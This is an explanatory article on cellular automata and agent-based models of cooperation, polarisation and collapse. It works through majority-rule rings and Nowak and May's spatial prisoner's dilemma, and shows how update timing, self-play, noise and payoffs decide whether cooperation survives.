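# Cooperation, polarisation and collapse from local rules: cellular automata, agent-based models and societies of AI systems

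## What are cellular automata and agent-based models, and what counts as an emergent outcome?

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. Each cell's state changes by a fixed rule that depends on the states of nearby cells. An agent-based model simulates many separate agents that follow individual rules, may differ from one another, and may move or choose whom they meet. Researchers use both to study how population-wide patterns, such as general cooperation or a division into two camps, can arise when each cell or agent responds only to its own surroundings.

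Cellular automata are older than agent-based models. John von Neumann devised them around 1950, at the suggestion of his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, while looking for a system that could make exact copies of itself. Each cell in his version had 29 possible states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012). Agent-based models date from the 1970s and 1980s, when social scientists began to simulate residential segregation and cooperation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023).

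### Cells, neighbourhoods and updating

Specifying an automaton means choosing the shape of the grid, the possible states, the neighbourhood and the update rule. The neighbourhood is the set of nearby cells that can affect a given cell. On a square grid, it is usually either the four cells that share an edge with it (the von Neumann neighbourhood) or all eight surrounding cells (the Moore neighbourhood). The update rule determines a unit's next state from its own state and what it perceives of others. For an automaton, this rule is a table that lists the next state for each possible combination of a cell's own state and its neighbours' states. In a row of cells with two states, 0 and 1, where each cell has one neighbour on either side, there are eight such combinations. The table can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which researchers number from 0 to 255.

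The table must also cover ties, since a vote among four neighbours can end two against two. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2017), in *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata*, analysed majority voting on a two-dimensional grid under two tie rules, one where a tied cell keeps its colour and one where it always turns blue. They proved that both versions have sharp thresholds in their behaviour from a random start.

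The modeller also chooses whether units update all at once (synchronous updating) or one at a time (asynchronous updating). In one common asynchronous scheme, every agent revises once per round, in a new random order each time. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) build this scheme step by step in *Robustness and fragility*. Another choice is the starting conditions. A random start draws each cell's state by chance, and the modeller then repeats the run many times and looks at the spread of results. A fixed start is a pattern set by hand, so the modeller can trace each later change to its cause.

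This example uses a fixed start on a ring of ten cells, so cell 10 is next to cell 1. Under the local majority rule, each cell takes the state that is most common among itself and its two neighbours.

| | Cells 1 to 10 | Number of 1s | Unlike neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Synchronous, after one step | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Synchronous, after two steps | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 5 | 2 |
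| One at a time, from cell 1 up to cell 10 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 7 | 2 |
| One at a time, from cell 10 down to cell 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the first synchronous step, cells 3, 4, 5 and 6 all flip because both neighbours of each cell are in the opposite state. In the second step, only cells 4 and 5 still meet this condition, so only they flip. Every cell then matches at least one neighbour, which gives its state at least two votes out of three, and the ring stops changing, with one block of 1s and one block of 0s.

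The last two lines of the table start from the same pattern and apply the same rule. Only the order of updating differs, and it determines whether seven cells or three end at 1. Cell 4 shows why. If cell 3 has already turned to 1, cell 4 has a neighbour at 1 and stays at 1. If cell 5 is updated first and stays at 0, cell 4 still has no neighbour at 1 and turns to 0.

Such a ring normally freezes into blocks. *The Structure of Configurations in One-Dimensional Majority Cellular Automata* (Nakar and Ron, 2022) covers the general case, in which each cell counts *r* neighbours on either side. A block of at least *r* + 1 equal cells then never changes. For *r* = 1, the only other pattern that can persist is strict alternation, 0101010101. Under synchronous updating this pattern never settles, because every cell differs from both its neighbours and so all the cells flip at every step. Large rings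 with random starts almost never end that way. Nakar and Ron cite simulations in which rings of 1,000 cells tended to settle in fewer than five steps.

The perpetual flipping also depends on all cells updating at once. If the cells of the alternating ring update one at a time, starting at cell 1 with a 0 there, a single pass turns every cell to 1. Tosic and Agha proved in 2004 that for a family of threshold rules, including majority, repeating cycles can occur under parallel updating but never under sequential updating. Rule 15, under which each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, shows a similar contrast. If all cells update at once, most patterns travel round the ring for ever, inverting at each step. *On the Convergence of Elementary Cellular Automata under Sequential Update Modes* (2025) proves that if the cells update in order round a ring of even size, the ring stops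 changing, whatever its starting pattern.

### From cells to agents

An agent-based model relaxes the automaton's restrictions. On the ring above, an outvoted unit could move away instead of changing its state, or it could store the last five votes and act on their average. Some units could have a higher threshold than others. A network could also replace the ring, giving some units two contacts and others two hundred.

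Each relaxation can make a model harder to analyse. Tošić (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Possible Dynamics of Cellular and Graph Automata Models*, compares uniform threshold automata, whose long-run behaviour a computer can always work out with reasonable effort, with close relatives that have irregular connections or units following two different rules. For several of these relatives, the task is intractable in the worst case, meaning that no known method is faster than running the system. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, warns of a more everyday difficulty. When a model has many adjustable parameters, the modeller can easily miss that the result is driven by parameters other than those they set out to study.

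A newer kind of unit is the language-model agent, a program that gives a large language model a description of the agent's situation and uses the model's output to set the agent's next action. The description might include the payoffs of a game, the last moves of three neighbours and an instruction to answer with one word. Such an agent can occupy a node in a network or a cell of an automaton. Unlike the units described above, it has no written update rule. Its rule is however the model responds to the text. That response may involve chance and may change with the wording, so an experimenter has to measure the rule from the agent's choices before comparing it with a classical rule.

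### Why defection wins when everyone can meet everyone

A model can also be simplified by removing the neighbourhoods. In a well-mixed population, any unit is equally likely to meet any other. A mean-field model describes such a population by having each unit respond to the population average instead of to particular neighbours. These models are easy to solve and provide a baseline for judging what neighbourhoods add.

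The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Jansson's version, two companies share a market worth 4. If both cooperate by keeping their prices up, each gets 2. If only one defects, for example by running an advertising campaign that costs 1, it takes all the other's customers and ends up with 3, while the other gets 0. If both advertise, they still split the market, but each is left with 1 after paying for its campaign. The first number in each box is the payoff of the player on the left.

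| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A defector gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, while a cooperator gets 2 and 0. If a share *x* of a well-mixed population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2*x* on average and a defector earns 3*x* + (1 − *x*), which is 2*x* + 1. The defector is therefore ahead by 1, however many cooperators there are.

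Modelling how the population changes over time requires a rule for how strategies spread. Biologists and social scientists both use the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to its lead in payoff. The rate of change of *x* is *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff). When that difference is −1, the rate is −*x*(1 − *x*), which is negative whenever both strategies are present. A population that begins with 99% cooperators falls to half cooperators after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2. The average payoff is 1 + *x*, so it falls from nearly 2 to nearly 1, even though defectors do better than cooperators throughout.

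The argument depends on the players mixing. On a grid, where players meet only their neighbours, a cooperator surrounded by four cooperators collects 8 and a defector surrounded by four defectors collects 4. Whether that local advantage can sustain cooperation depends on what happens at the edges of the clusters. Cooperation can survive in the grid model that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992.

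### Measuring an outcome

Words such as "polarised" and "collapsed" are too vague for comparing a simulation with an experiment, so each needs to be defined by a number that describes the whole population. A simple measure of cooperation is the share of cooperative choices in a round, usually averaged over late rounds to reduce the influence of the starting conditions.

Opinions can end in consensus (one shared opinion), polarisation (two opposed camps) or fragmentation (more than two separate clusters). If opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, one can count clusters by sorting the opinions and splitting the list wherever the gap between consecutive opinions exceeds a stated tolerance. This count gives a lone dissenter the same weight as half the population, so a common remedy is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared cluster shares. Two equal camps then score 2, a split of 70 to 30 scores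 about 1.7, and a split of 98 to 2 scores 1.04, which is consensus for most purposes. The score doesn't measure distance, so equal camps at 0.45 and 0.55 score the same as equal camps at 0 and 1. A claim of polarisation therefore also needs a measure of how far apart the camps are, such as the variance of opinions, which is 0.0025 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Shares also don't show where the opinions are. In the synchronous run on the ring, the number of unlike neighbouring pairs falls from six to two, but the number of 1s stays at five, so anyone tracking only the number of 1s would see no change.

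Collapse is a fast fall in cooperation, or in a shared resource, to a low level from which the system does not recover by itself. A modeller must define how low, how fast and how long to wait for a recovery, preferably before running the model. If cooperation drops from 80% to 10% in five rounds and is back at 80% twenty rounds later, the drop was a fluctuation rather than a collapse. In the well-mixed population above, cooperation falls from 90% to 10% in about 4.4 units of time and does not recover. Whether this is a collapse depends on whether 4.4 units is fast for that system.

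### What "emergent" means

An outcome is emergent if it is not written into any single rule and somebody has to derive or simulate it. The blocks on the ring are emergent because the majority rule refers only to three cells, not to blocks or their number or length. If the rule had been "turn to 1 whatever the neighbours do", the ring would have reached consensus in one step, but that consensus would not have been emergent because it was already written into the rule.

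Some philosophers define emergence more strictly. In 1997 Mark Bedau proposed calling a large-scale state emergent only if direct simulation is the only way to derive it from knowledge of the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a good objection, based on automata designed to determine which of two states has the majority across an entire row. In one such automaton, the boundaries between regions move along the row and collide like particles. Researchers can predict the final result from the collisions alone, without simulating each cell, so the result would not be emergent on Bedau's definition, even though no cell's rule contains it. The broader definition avoids this problem and also covers the ring, where a few lines of reasoning show in advance that two equal neighbours will keep each other from changing.

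Such reasoning is often not possible. Pita (2026), in *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata*, observes that after four decades there is still no general method for working out the mechanisms behind an automaton's patterns from its rule table, and offers a partial one. He uses the table alone to count the local arrangements in which neighbouring cells cannot influence each other's next state. Across the 88 essentially different rules for rows of two-state cells, this count has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of the running pattern made up of such independent regions. That is a strong correlation for a single number, but it concerns one feature of the simplest automata. For most agent-based models, simulation remains the practical method.

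### Three things a model can be for

Joshua Epstein, an early advocate of agent-based modelling, argued for simulation with the slogan "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." But a researcher can grow a pattern in a simulation without explaining any actual instance of it.

A successful run shows that a set of rules can produce an outcome. In Jansson's example, newcomers arrive one at a time and choose among five restaurants, with a probability proportional to each restaurant's current number of guests plus one. Each guest has a 2% chance of leaving per step. Popularity becomes uneven, but no restaurant keeps the lead. If these numbers are raised to a power greater than 1, so that newcomers favour crowded places more than in proportion, one restaurant comes to dominate. The model doesn't include food quality, so conformity is *sufficient* to produce a runaway favourite,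 and an observer can't conclude from a queue alone that the food is good.

To explain a particular case, we need evidence from that case that people copied one another and that rival mechanisms, such as better food, explain the queue less well. Experiments can help to show that a mechanism operates in people at all. Jansson describes an experiment in which participants chose among unfamiliar songs, only some of the participants having information about what others had chosen. When participants had that information, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict for any given song.

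To make a prediction, a modeller must state something not yet known and then check it. Reproducing data that were available while the model was being adjusted does not count, since a model with enough parameters can match almost any curve. A formula can predict well without resembling the mechanism behind the data, and a sound explanation may give no usable forecast. Jansson thinks coarse predictions are usually the best one can hope for in social systems, and cites the epidemic models of 2020, which were useful for judging roughly whether a measure would flatten the curve of infections but much less useful for predicting how many people would fall ill.

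## How can cooperation survive when players copy their most successful neighbour?

Cooperators die out in a well-mixed population, but on a grid they can survive if they are next to one another. The biologists Nowak and May showed in 1992 that this is possible even when players have no memory, make no plans and only copy whoever nearby has just scored highest.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already put the prisoner's dilemma on a grid in 1984, but his players met the same four neighbours repeatedly. Most played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the other player's last move, so a defector faced retaliation. Nowak and May removed retaliation by having each pair play once per step and making each player either a cooperator or a defector. Nowak and Sigmund observe in *Games on Grids* (1999) that, in hindsight, Axelrod's simulations already hinted at Nowak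 and May's result, because his "repeated" games lasted only 1.5 rounds on average.

### The rules of the 1992 automaton

Each cell of a square grid holds one player. In every step, each player plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector plays a cooperator, the defector gets *b*, which lies between 1 and 2, and the cooperator gets 0. A cooperator's score is therefore the number of cooperators in the 3×3 square centred on it, and a defector's score is *b* times the number of cooperators among its eight neighbours. After scoring, all players update at once, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer in its own 3×3 square, itself included.

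This model is a cellular automaton. A cell's next state depends on its neighbours' scores, which in turn depend on their own neighbours. The rule therefore takes in 25 cells, and its full table would need 2²⁵ lines, or about 33.6 million.

### Finding the thresholds by counting

Cooperators score whole numbers and defectors score multiples of *b*, so the grid's behaviour can change only at particular values of *b*, which can be found just by counting neighbours.

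A single defector in a field of cooperators scores 8*b*. The eight cooperators around it score 8, because each has one defector in its square, but each also has a neighbour further out that scores 9. They switch to defection only if 8*b* exceeds 9, so the lone defector spreads when *b* is above 1.125. It then becomes a 3×3 block, and the scores in and around it are as follows.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
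| 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 5*b* | 3*b* | 5*b* | 7 |
| 6 | 3*b* | 0 | 3*b* | 6 |
| 7 | 5*b* | 3*b* | 5*b* | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

All cells beyond this square score 9. Each of the 16 cooperators in the outer ring touches both a cell that scores 9 and a corner of the block, which scores 5*b*. The ring turns to defection if 5*b* exceeds 9, so if *b* is above 1.8. Between 1.6 and 1.8 the block doesn't change. Between 1.4 and 1.6 it loses its corners in one step, leaving a cross, and the arms of the cross in the next, leaving a lone defector that can spread again. Between 1.125 and 1.4 the pattern alternates between nine defectors and one.

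When *b* is above 1.8, the block grows to 5×5, and the middle cell of each side no longer touches a corner. The defector in that cell scores 3*b*, as do the defectors on either side of it, while the cooperators opposite score 6. If *b* is below 2, the middle defector therefore switches to cooperation. In this step the block gains 20 cells near its corners and loses the 4 midpoints, so the number of defectors goes from 1 to 9 to 25 to 41, and the block is no longer square.

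Cooperators must start in groups to survive. A lone cooperator scores 1, from the game with itself, while its neighbours score *b*, so it disappears in one step. In a 2×2 block, each cooperator scores 4. A defector outside the block touches at most two cooperators, so it scores at most 2*b*. If *b* is below 2, all 12 surrounding cells copy the cooperators, and the block grows to 4×4, then 6×6 and so on. The same limit applies to a long straight front between cooperators and defectors, where a cooperator scores 6 (five neighbours and itself) and a defector scores 3*b*.

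So both kinds of cluster can expand between 1.8 and 2. These figures depend on self-play, which gives each cooperator an extra point. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) works through the counts without self-play, and every threshold changes.

| | With self-play | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|
| A lone defector spreads | *b* > 1.125 | *b* > 1 |
| A 3×3 block of defectors grows | *b* > 1.8 | *b* > 1.6 |
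| A 2×2 block of cooperators grows | *b* < 2 | *b* < 1.5 |
| A straight front of cooperators advances | *b* < 2 | *b* < 1.667 |
| Both kinds of cluster grow | 1.8 to 2 | 1.6 to 1.667 |
| Share of cooperators in that range | about 0.318 | about 0.30 |

When players don't play against themselves, a 2×2 block of cooperators dies out in the range of payoffs where clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can both grow, but a 3×3 block can still expand along its sides.

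### A steady share from shifting patterns

When both kinds of cluster expand, they collide, break up and form again. No region stays cooperative for long, but Nowak and May found by simulation that the overall share of cooperators settles down. Nowak and Sigmund give this share as 0.3178 for *b* between 1.8 and 2, with eight neighbours and self-play. They show that it emerges both from a random mixture and from a grid of cooperators with a single defector. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* provides code for rerunning the model, with *b* = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start.

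The figure holds for many starting patterns but not all. A grid of only cooperators never changes, and a grid with a single cooperator becomes all defectors after one step. Outside the range in which both kinds of cluster grow, the final share depends strongly on the starting pattern, according to Nowak. He also points out that a finite grid has finitely many patterns, so it must eventually fall into a repeating cycle, though this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

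The shape of the grid affects this steady share more than it affects survival. Nowak finds that cooperators and defectors still coexist for some values of *b* on a hexagonal grid, where each cell has six neighbours, but the patterns are more static and the perpetual reshuffling does not occur. Cells scattered at random over a plane also give static patterns.

### Why clusters protect cooperators

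In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of players, so defectors earn more. On the grid, cooperators in clusters mostly meet each other. A cooperator on a straight front has five cooperating neighbours, while the defector facing it has only three. For *b* below 2, this difference outweighs the extra payoff from defecting.

A successful defector also loses the cooperators it exploits, because its neighbours copy it. With *b* = 1.9, a lone defector scores 15.2, more than any cooperator can. All its neighbours then become defectors, so one step later it is at the centre of a block of nine defectors and scores 0.

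The copying rule also protects clusters because cooperators at the edge can copy higher-scoring cooperators further inside. At *b* = 1.5, the corner defectors of a 3×3 block score 7.5, while most of the cooperators that touch them score 6 or 7. Those cooperators would switch if they compared themselves only with the defectors, but each also has a cooperating neighbour behind it that scores 9, so it copies that neighbour and keeps cooperating.

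For the same reason, average payoffs don't reliably predict which strategy will spread. Nowak and Sigmund describe versions with an element of chance in which cooperators die out even though they consistently earn more on average than defectors. Most defectors in these runs are far from any cooperator and earn little. The few at the boundary earn a lot, and they are the only defectors that cooperators can copy.

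### Five regimes for a stricter dilemma

Nowak and May's payoffs are more favourable to cooperators than those of a strict prisoner's dilemma. A player facing a defector gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, whereas in the strict game it would get more by defecting. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, 2002) uses the strict game and works out the consequences for a range of payoffs.

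Their players each have four neighbours and do not play against themselves. A player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *T*, ranges from 3 to 6, and the payoff for mutual defection, *P*, ranges from 0 to 3. They compared the scores of a cooperator and a defector at the boundary for each possible number of cooperating neighbours. The resulting inequalities divide the plane of *T* and *P* into five regions, which they labelled A to E.

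| Regime | Outcome from a random start | Example | Range of *b* with Nowak and May's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperators in the majority, in large stable domains | *T* = 3.5, *P* = 0.5 | 1 to 1.33 |
| B | Cooperators in the minority, in domains that keep shifting | *T* = 3.9, *P* = 0.5 | 1.33 to 1.5 |
| C | Cooperators only in small, fixed clusters | *T* = 4.5, *P* = 1 | 1.5 to 2 |
| D | Defectors take over, though a perfectly straight front would hold | *T* = 5.5, *P* = 1 | does not occur |
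| E | Defectors take over from any start that includes them | *T* = 5, *P* = 2.5 | does not occur |

The borders between regimes depend on how many cooperating neighbours a defector needs to earn more than 12, the payoff of a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours. When three are enough (3*T* + *P* > 12), defectors can cut into the large domains of regime A. When two are enough (2*T* + 2*P* > 12), only a straight front can resist them, and when one is enough (*T* + 3*P* > 12), nothing can. Schweitzer and colleagues started each of the first three regimes from a single cluster of nine cooperators on a grid of 40 by 40 cells. With the example payoffs for A, the cluster grew to 52% of the grid. With those for B, it grew and then split into pieces that grew and split in turn. With those for C, it stopped growing at 13 cells.

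The last column of the table shows that when *P* is 0, as in the 1992 result, the two regimes in which space does not protect cooperators cannot arise, whatever the value of *b*. The standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) lie exactly on the border between C and D, and defectors take over from a random start. Nowak and Sigmund report that Lindgren and Nordahl found the same limit in simulations in 1994, with defectors winning once *T* + *P* is more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation.

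The advertising companies from the previous section are also on this line, since 3 + 1 is twice 2. On a straight front, a cooperating company collects 6 from its three cooperating neighbours. The defector facing it also collects 6, with 3 from its one cooperating neighbour and 1 from each of its three defecting neighbours, so neither side advances. Where the front is uneven, a defector with two cooperating neighbours collects 8, the same as a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate.

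More contact can help cooperators spread, but it can also put them at risk of dying out. In a variant, Schweitzer and colleagues let all five members of each neighbourhood play one another, so each cell also played more distant cells. With the payoffs of regime A, the cluster of nine grew to 95% of the grid instead of 52%. From a random start with half the cells cooperating, however, cooperators almost vanished in the first three steps before they recovered.

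### Players who remember the last move

Neighbours usually meet more than once, so they can respond to each other's earlier moves. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) examines which responses do best on a grid when players sometimes make mistakes. Each strategy consists of two probabilities, *p* for cooperating after the other player has cooperated and *q* for cooperating after the other has defected, so *q* measures forgiveness. Neither probability can be exactly 0 or 1, so tit for tat becomes *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.01.

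Such mistakes sharply reduce cooperation between tit-for-tat players. When two players use the same strategy, their long-run rate of cooperation *c* satisfies *c* = *pc* + *q*(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*). Two tit-for-tat players cooperate only 50% of the time, because one slip sets off a long exchange of retaliation. Raising *q* to 0.3 increases the rate to 97%, and raising it to 0.5 increases the rate to 98%.

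More forgiveness brings more cooperation among copies of the same strategy, but it also invites exploitation by others. Nowak and Sigmund found in 1992 that, in a well-mixed population, these effects balance at a *q* of about one third. Grim reproduced this with 121 strategies over 12,000 generations. Near-constant defectors led at first, but tit for tat had displaced them by generation 250. Strategies with a *q* of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 then took over one after another.

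Grim then placed the 121 strategies at random on a 100-by-100 grid, kept the same payoffs, and had each cell copy its highest-scoring neighbour. The winner was usually only slightly forgiving, with a *q* of 0.1. Grim attributed this to the size of the grid. In the well-mixed run, the strategy with *q* = 0.3 had shrunk to less than a trillionth of the population before it recovered, but on a grid of 10,000 cells a strategy that rare would have died out.

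To get round this, he started with eight strategies and scattered a new one across the grid whenever one died out. The runs almost always ended with a *q* between 0.4 and 0.6. When he instead added a six-cell cluster with a random strategy every generation, strategies with a *q* of 0.5 or 0.6 came to dominate. Clusters explain the difference from the well-mixed case. The strategy with a *q* of one third can resist any single invader, but a block of four players with *q* = 0.5 can displace it because they earn much of their score from one another.

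Grim names two thirds as the best value, twice the figure for well-mixed populations. That number comes from a survey of which strategies small clusters can overrun, not from a proof, and his evolving populations stopped somewhat lower. The direction of the effect is better supported than its exact size. The effect remained when he updated only a random half or quarter of the cells at a time, and Lindgren and Nordahl's simulations also count against strict retaliation. With a 1% error rate and players who recall only the other's last move, tit for tat took over the whole grid in less than a thousandth of the range of payoffs they studied, while unconditional cooperation dominated in a much larger part. When players could also recall their own last move, a strategy called Pavlov prevailed in more than half of the range. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round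 and defects otherwise.

### What the grid model establishes

Nowak and May's automaton shows that cooperation can persist among players who cannot remember, anticipate or recognise anyone, so none of these abilities is necessary for it. Nowak and Sigmund add that cooperators do not need family structure either. This is clearly right if cells change by imitation. But if a cell changes because a neighbour's offspring has taken it over, the members of a cluster may well share an ancestor, and cooperators are then helping their relatives. Even then, players do not need to know who their relatives are, because offspring stay close to where they were born and relatives therefore tend to be neighbours.

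Cooperators also survive only as a minority. At a share of 0.318, more than two thirds of the players defect. The range of payoffs that lets cooperators spread is narrow once they lose something by cooperating with a defector. In *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games*, Hauert (2002) sets the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, and a cooperator loses an amount *s* against a defector. With four neighbours, a 2×2 block of cooperators can then grow only if *T*, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, is below 2 − 2*s*. A loss of 0.25 lowers this limit from 2 to 1.5, and at a loss of 0.5 no prisoner's dilemma satisfies the condition. Hauert finds that this small region roughly matches the one where space helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, and that it shrinks further when copying involves chance.

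The result also depends on the copying rule and the timing of updates. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that cooperation can vanish when cells update one at a time. Under another copying rule, cooperation's survival on a network depends on whether the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the average number of neighbours. Whether people copy their most successful neighbour at all is a question for experiments.

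Space does not favour cooperation in every game either. In the snowdrift game, cooperating against a defector gives a higher payoff than defecting does, as when a driver would rather clear a snowdrift alone than stay stuck behind it. Cooperators and defectors therefore coexist even in a well-mixed population. Hauert found that putting this game on a grid generally lowers the share of cooperators, whereas Killingback and Doebeli had reported the opposite in 1996. Hauert concluded that the direction of the effect depends on the payoffs and on how random the copying is.

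## Which small changes to the rules make spatial cooperation disappear?

With *b* at 1.85, Nowak and May's automaton settles at about 32% cooperators. Cooperation collapses if the cells update one at a time, if players no longer play against themselves, or if two defectors get 0.1 each instead of 0. A cooperator on a straight front scores 6 and the defector facing it scores 5.55, so a slight change in the rules can give the defector the higher score.

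### Updating one cell at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that social systems seldom have a global clock. People and animals act at different moments, often on delayed or imperfect information.

To test whether simultaneous updating matters, Huberman and Glance placed a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated together, the grid produced the same symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had found, with both strategies still present after 217 generations. Huberman and Glance then divided each generation into steps so short that at most one player updated in each. The copying rule stayed the same, but within about a hundred generations every player was a defector. They report that the grid always ended this way if it started with at least one defector.

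This may happen because a defector that switches to cooperation alone can soon switch back. Suppose *b* is 1.85 and one defector on a straight front switches while the cells beside it wait. It has three cooperating neighbours and scores 4, including the game with itself. The defectors on either side now touch four cooperators instead of three, so each scores 4*b*, or 7.4. Its highest-scoring cooperating neighbour scores only 7, so it switches back to defection at its next update. The same happens whenever *b* is above 1.75, because 4*b* is then more than 7. If the whole row had switched together, the new cooperator would have had no defectors beside it.

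Updating cells one at a time stalls the cooperators' advance along straight fronts but not the defectors' advance at corners. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators, and a cell that copies it touches between five and seven.

Huberman and Glance also tried a compromise in which players updated singly but compared out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived.

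In *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied that cooperators and defectors can also coexist in continuous time, on irregular arrays, and when the highest scorer does not always win the cell. They also defended synchronous updating as realistic for many organisms, which interact in one phase and reproduce in the next. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009), the reply showed that synchronous and continuous-time updating give similar results for some values of *b* but lead to different steady states when *b* is between 1.8 and 2.

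Saif and Gade tested cases between synchronous and one-at-a-time updating. They set *b* at 1.83 and let each player update with probability *p* in every step, so *p* = 1 is the original automaton and a *p* near 0 is effectively one-at-a-time updating. Over most of the range, cooperators died out as quickly as under one-at-a-time updating. On a grid of 60 by 60 cells, they still died out at *p* = 0.8925, though much more slowly, and survived at *p* = 0.905. Just below the threshold, the mixture of strategies was metastable, lasting a very long time before it collapsed.

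So about nine players in ten must move at the same time. A defector that misses its turn while the row around it switches to cooperation is left with five cooperating neighbours. It then scores 5*b*, which is more than the best-placed cooperator's 9 points when *b* exceeds 1.8. Such defectors can start new outbreaks of defection, and Saif and Gade found that timing matters above this same value of *b*.

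They describe the change at the threshold as a jump. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014), a survey, reports that Grilo and Correia also found abrupt effects from smooth changes in the degree of synchrony. The survey likens these effects to a continuous transition, in which cooperation falls steeply to zero without a jump.

Huberman and Glance were right that the steady share of 0.318 depends on synchronous updating. But they went too far in doubting that territory helps cooperators at all, because cooperation survives one-at-a-time updating at lower values of *b*. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) compared the two kinds of updating across a wide range of games and several copying rules, and found that timing usually made little difference. When players copied their best neighbour, timing mattered much only for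 a small set of payoffs, which included Huberman and Glance's.

### Copying with an element of chance

The 1994 reply is less convincing about probabilistic copying. Roca and colleagues simulated 1,681 combinations of payoffs, 100 times each, with 10,000 players. Under one of their rules, the replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour scored more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in their scores. With this rule, the grid had a negligible effect on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Of the rules they compared, only copying the best neighbour significantly increased cooperation in that game.

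Roca and colleagues' finding counts against the broader claim that the benefit of space is robust. It is consistent with cooperators surviving some randomness at particular payoffs, because Roca and colleagues looked at the whole range, while Nowak and May's payoffs lie on the edge of the prisoner's dilemma.

They trace the difference to the shape of the fronts. When everyone copies the best neighbour, a straight front advances evenly. Chance makes the front ragged, and cooperators who get ahead of the others then face more defectors.

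Hauert concluded in a 2002 survey that the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma was almost independent of the copying rule. Roca and colleagues attribute this to runs that were too short. Hauert ran grids of 51 by 51 cells for 48 steps, but Roca and colleagues found that populations of about that size need well over 1,000 steps to settle, and they ran theirs for 10,000.

The network also matters, but some large changes to it are harmless. On a grid where each player has eight neighbours, many of those neighbours are also neighbours of each other. With four neighbours, none are, and Roca and colleagues found that such a grid gives much the same results as a random network with four links per player. On the eight-neighbour grid, rewiring each link at random with a probability of 1% made almost no difference because most of the triangles of mutual neighbours remained, even though the rewiring created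 shortcuts across the whole population.

### Noise, self-play and the payoff for mutual defection

*Robustness and fragility* changes the rules one at a time on an 81-by-81 grid, starting from *b* = 1.85. The table lists the paper's results alongside the scores on a straight front, which follow from counting neighbours.

| Rules | Cooperator on the front | Defector facing it | Long-run cooperation |
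|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 5.55 | about 32% |
| Random choice 4% of the time | 6 | 5.55 | about 15% |
| Random choice 5% of the time | 6 | 5.55 | about 3% |
| One player updates at a time | 6 | 5.55 | none |
| No self-play | 5 | 5.55 | none, except leftover clusters |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 | 6 | 6.15 | none, except leftover clusters |

Without self-play, cooperators lose their extra point, which is enough to put the defector ahead, so cooperators can no longer advance. Clusters of cooperators present at the start may survive, because those at the edges can still copy those inside, who score 8. Making the choice random in 1% of updates is enough to destroy these clusters.

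Raising the payoff for mutual defection to 0.1 turns the game into a strict prisoner's dilemma. The defector on the front plays six games against defectors, including one with itself, so its score rises by 0.6. A payoff of 0.075 is already the point at which it overtakes the cooperator on the front. The textbook also reports that no initial clusters survive at 0.58 or above, even without noise. This is consistent with the scores, since at 0.575 the defector on the front scores 9, as much as a cooperator in the middle of a cluster.

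Noise doesn't change the scores at the front, but it creates isolated mistakes, and mistaken defections have a larger effect than mistaken cooperation. One mistaken defection inside a cluster can start a growing block of defectors, while a lone cooperator among defectors disappears at the next step. With 5% noise, random choices alone would produce 2.5% cooperators, so almost none of the cooperation that clusters had sustained remains.

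The figures for noise also depend on how long the model runs. At low noise, the model has one regime in which both strategies coexist and another in which most players defect. Runs that begin with few cooperators tend to enter the mostly defecting regime first. The model can always switch from one regime to the other, but this can take an extremely long time.

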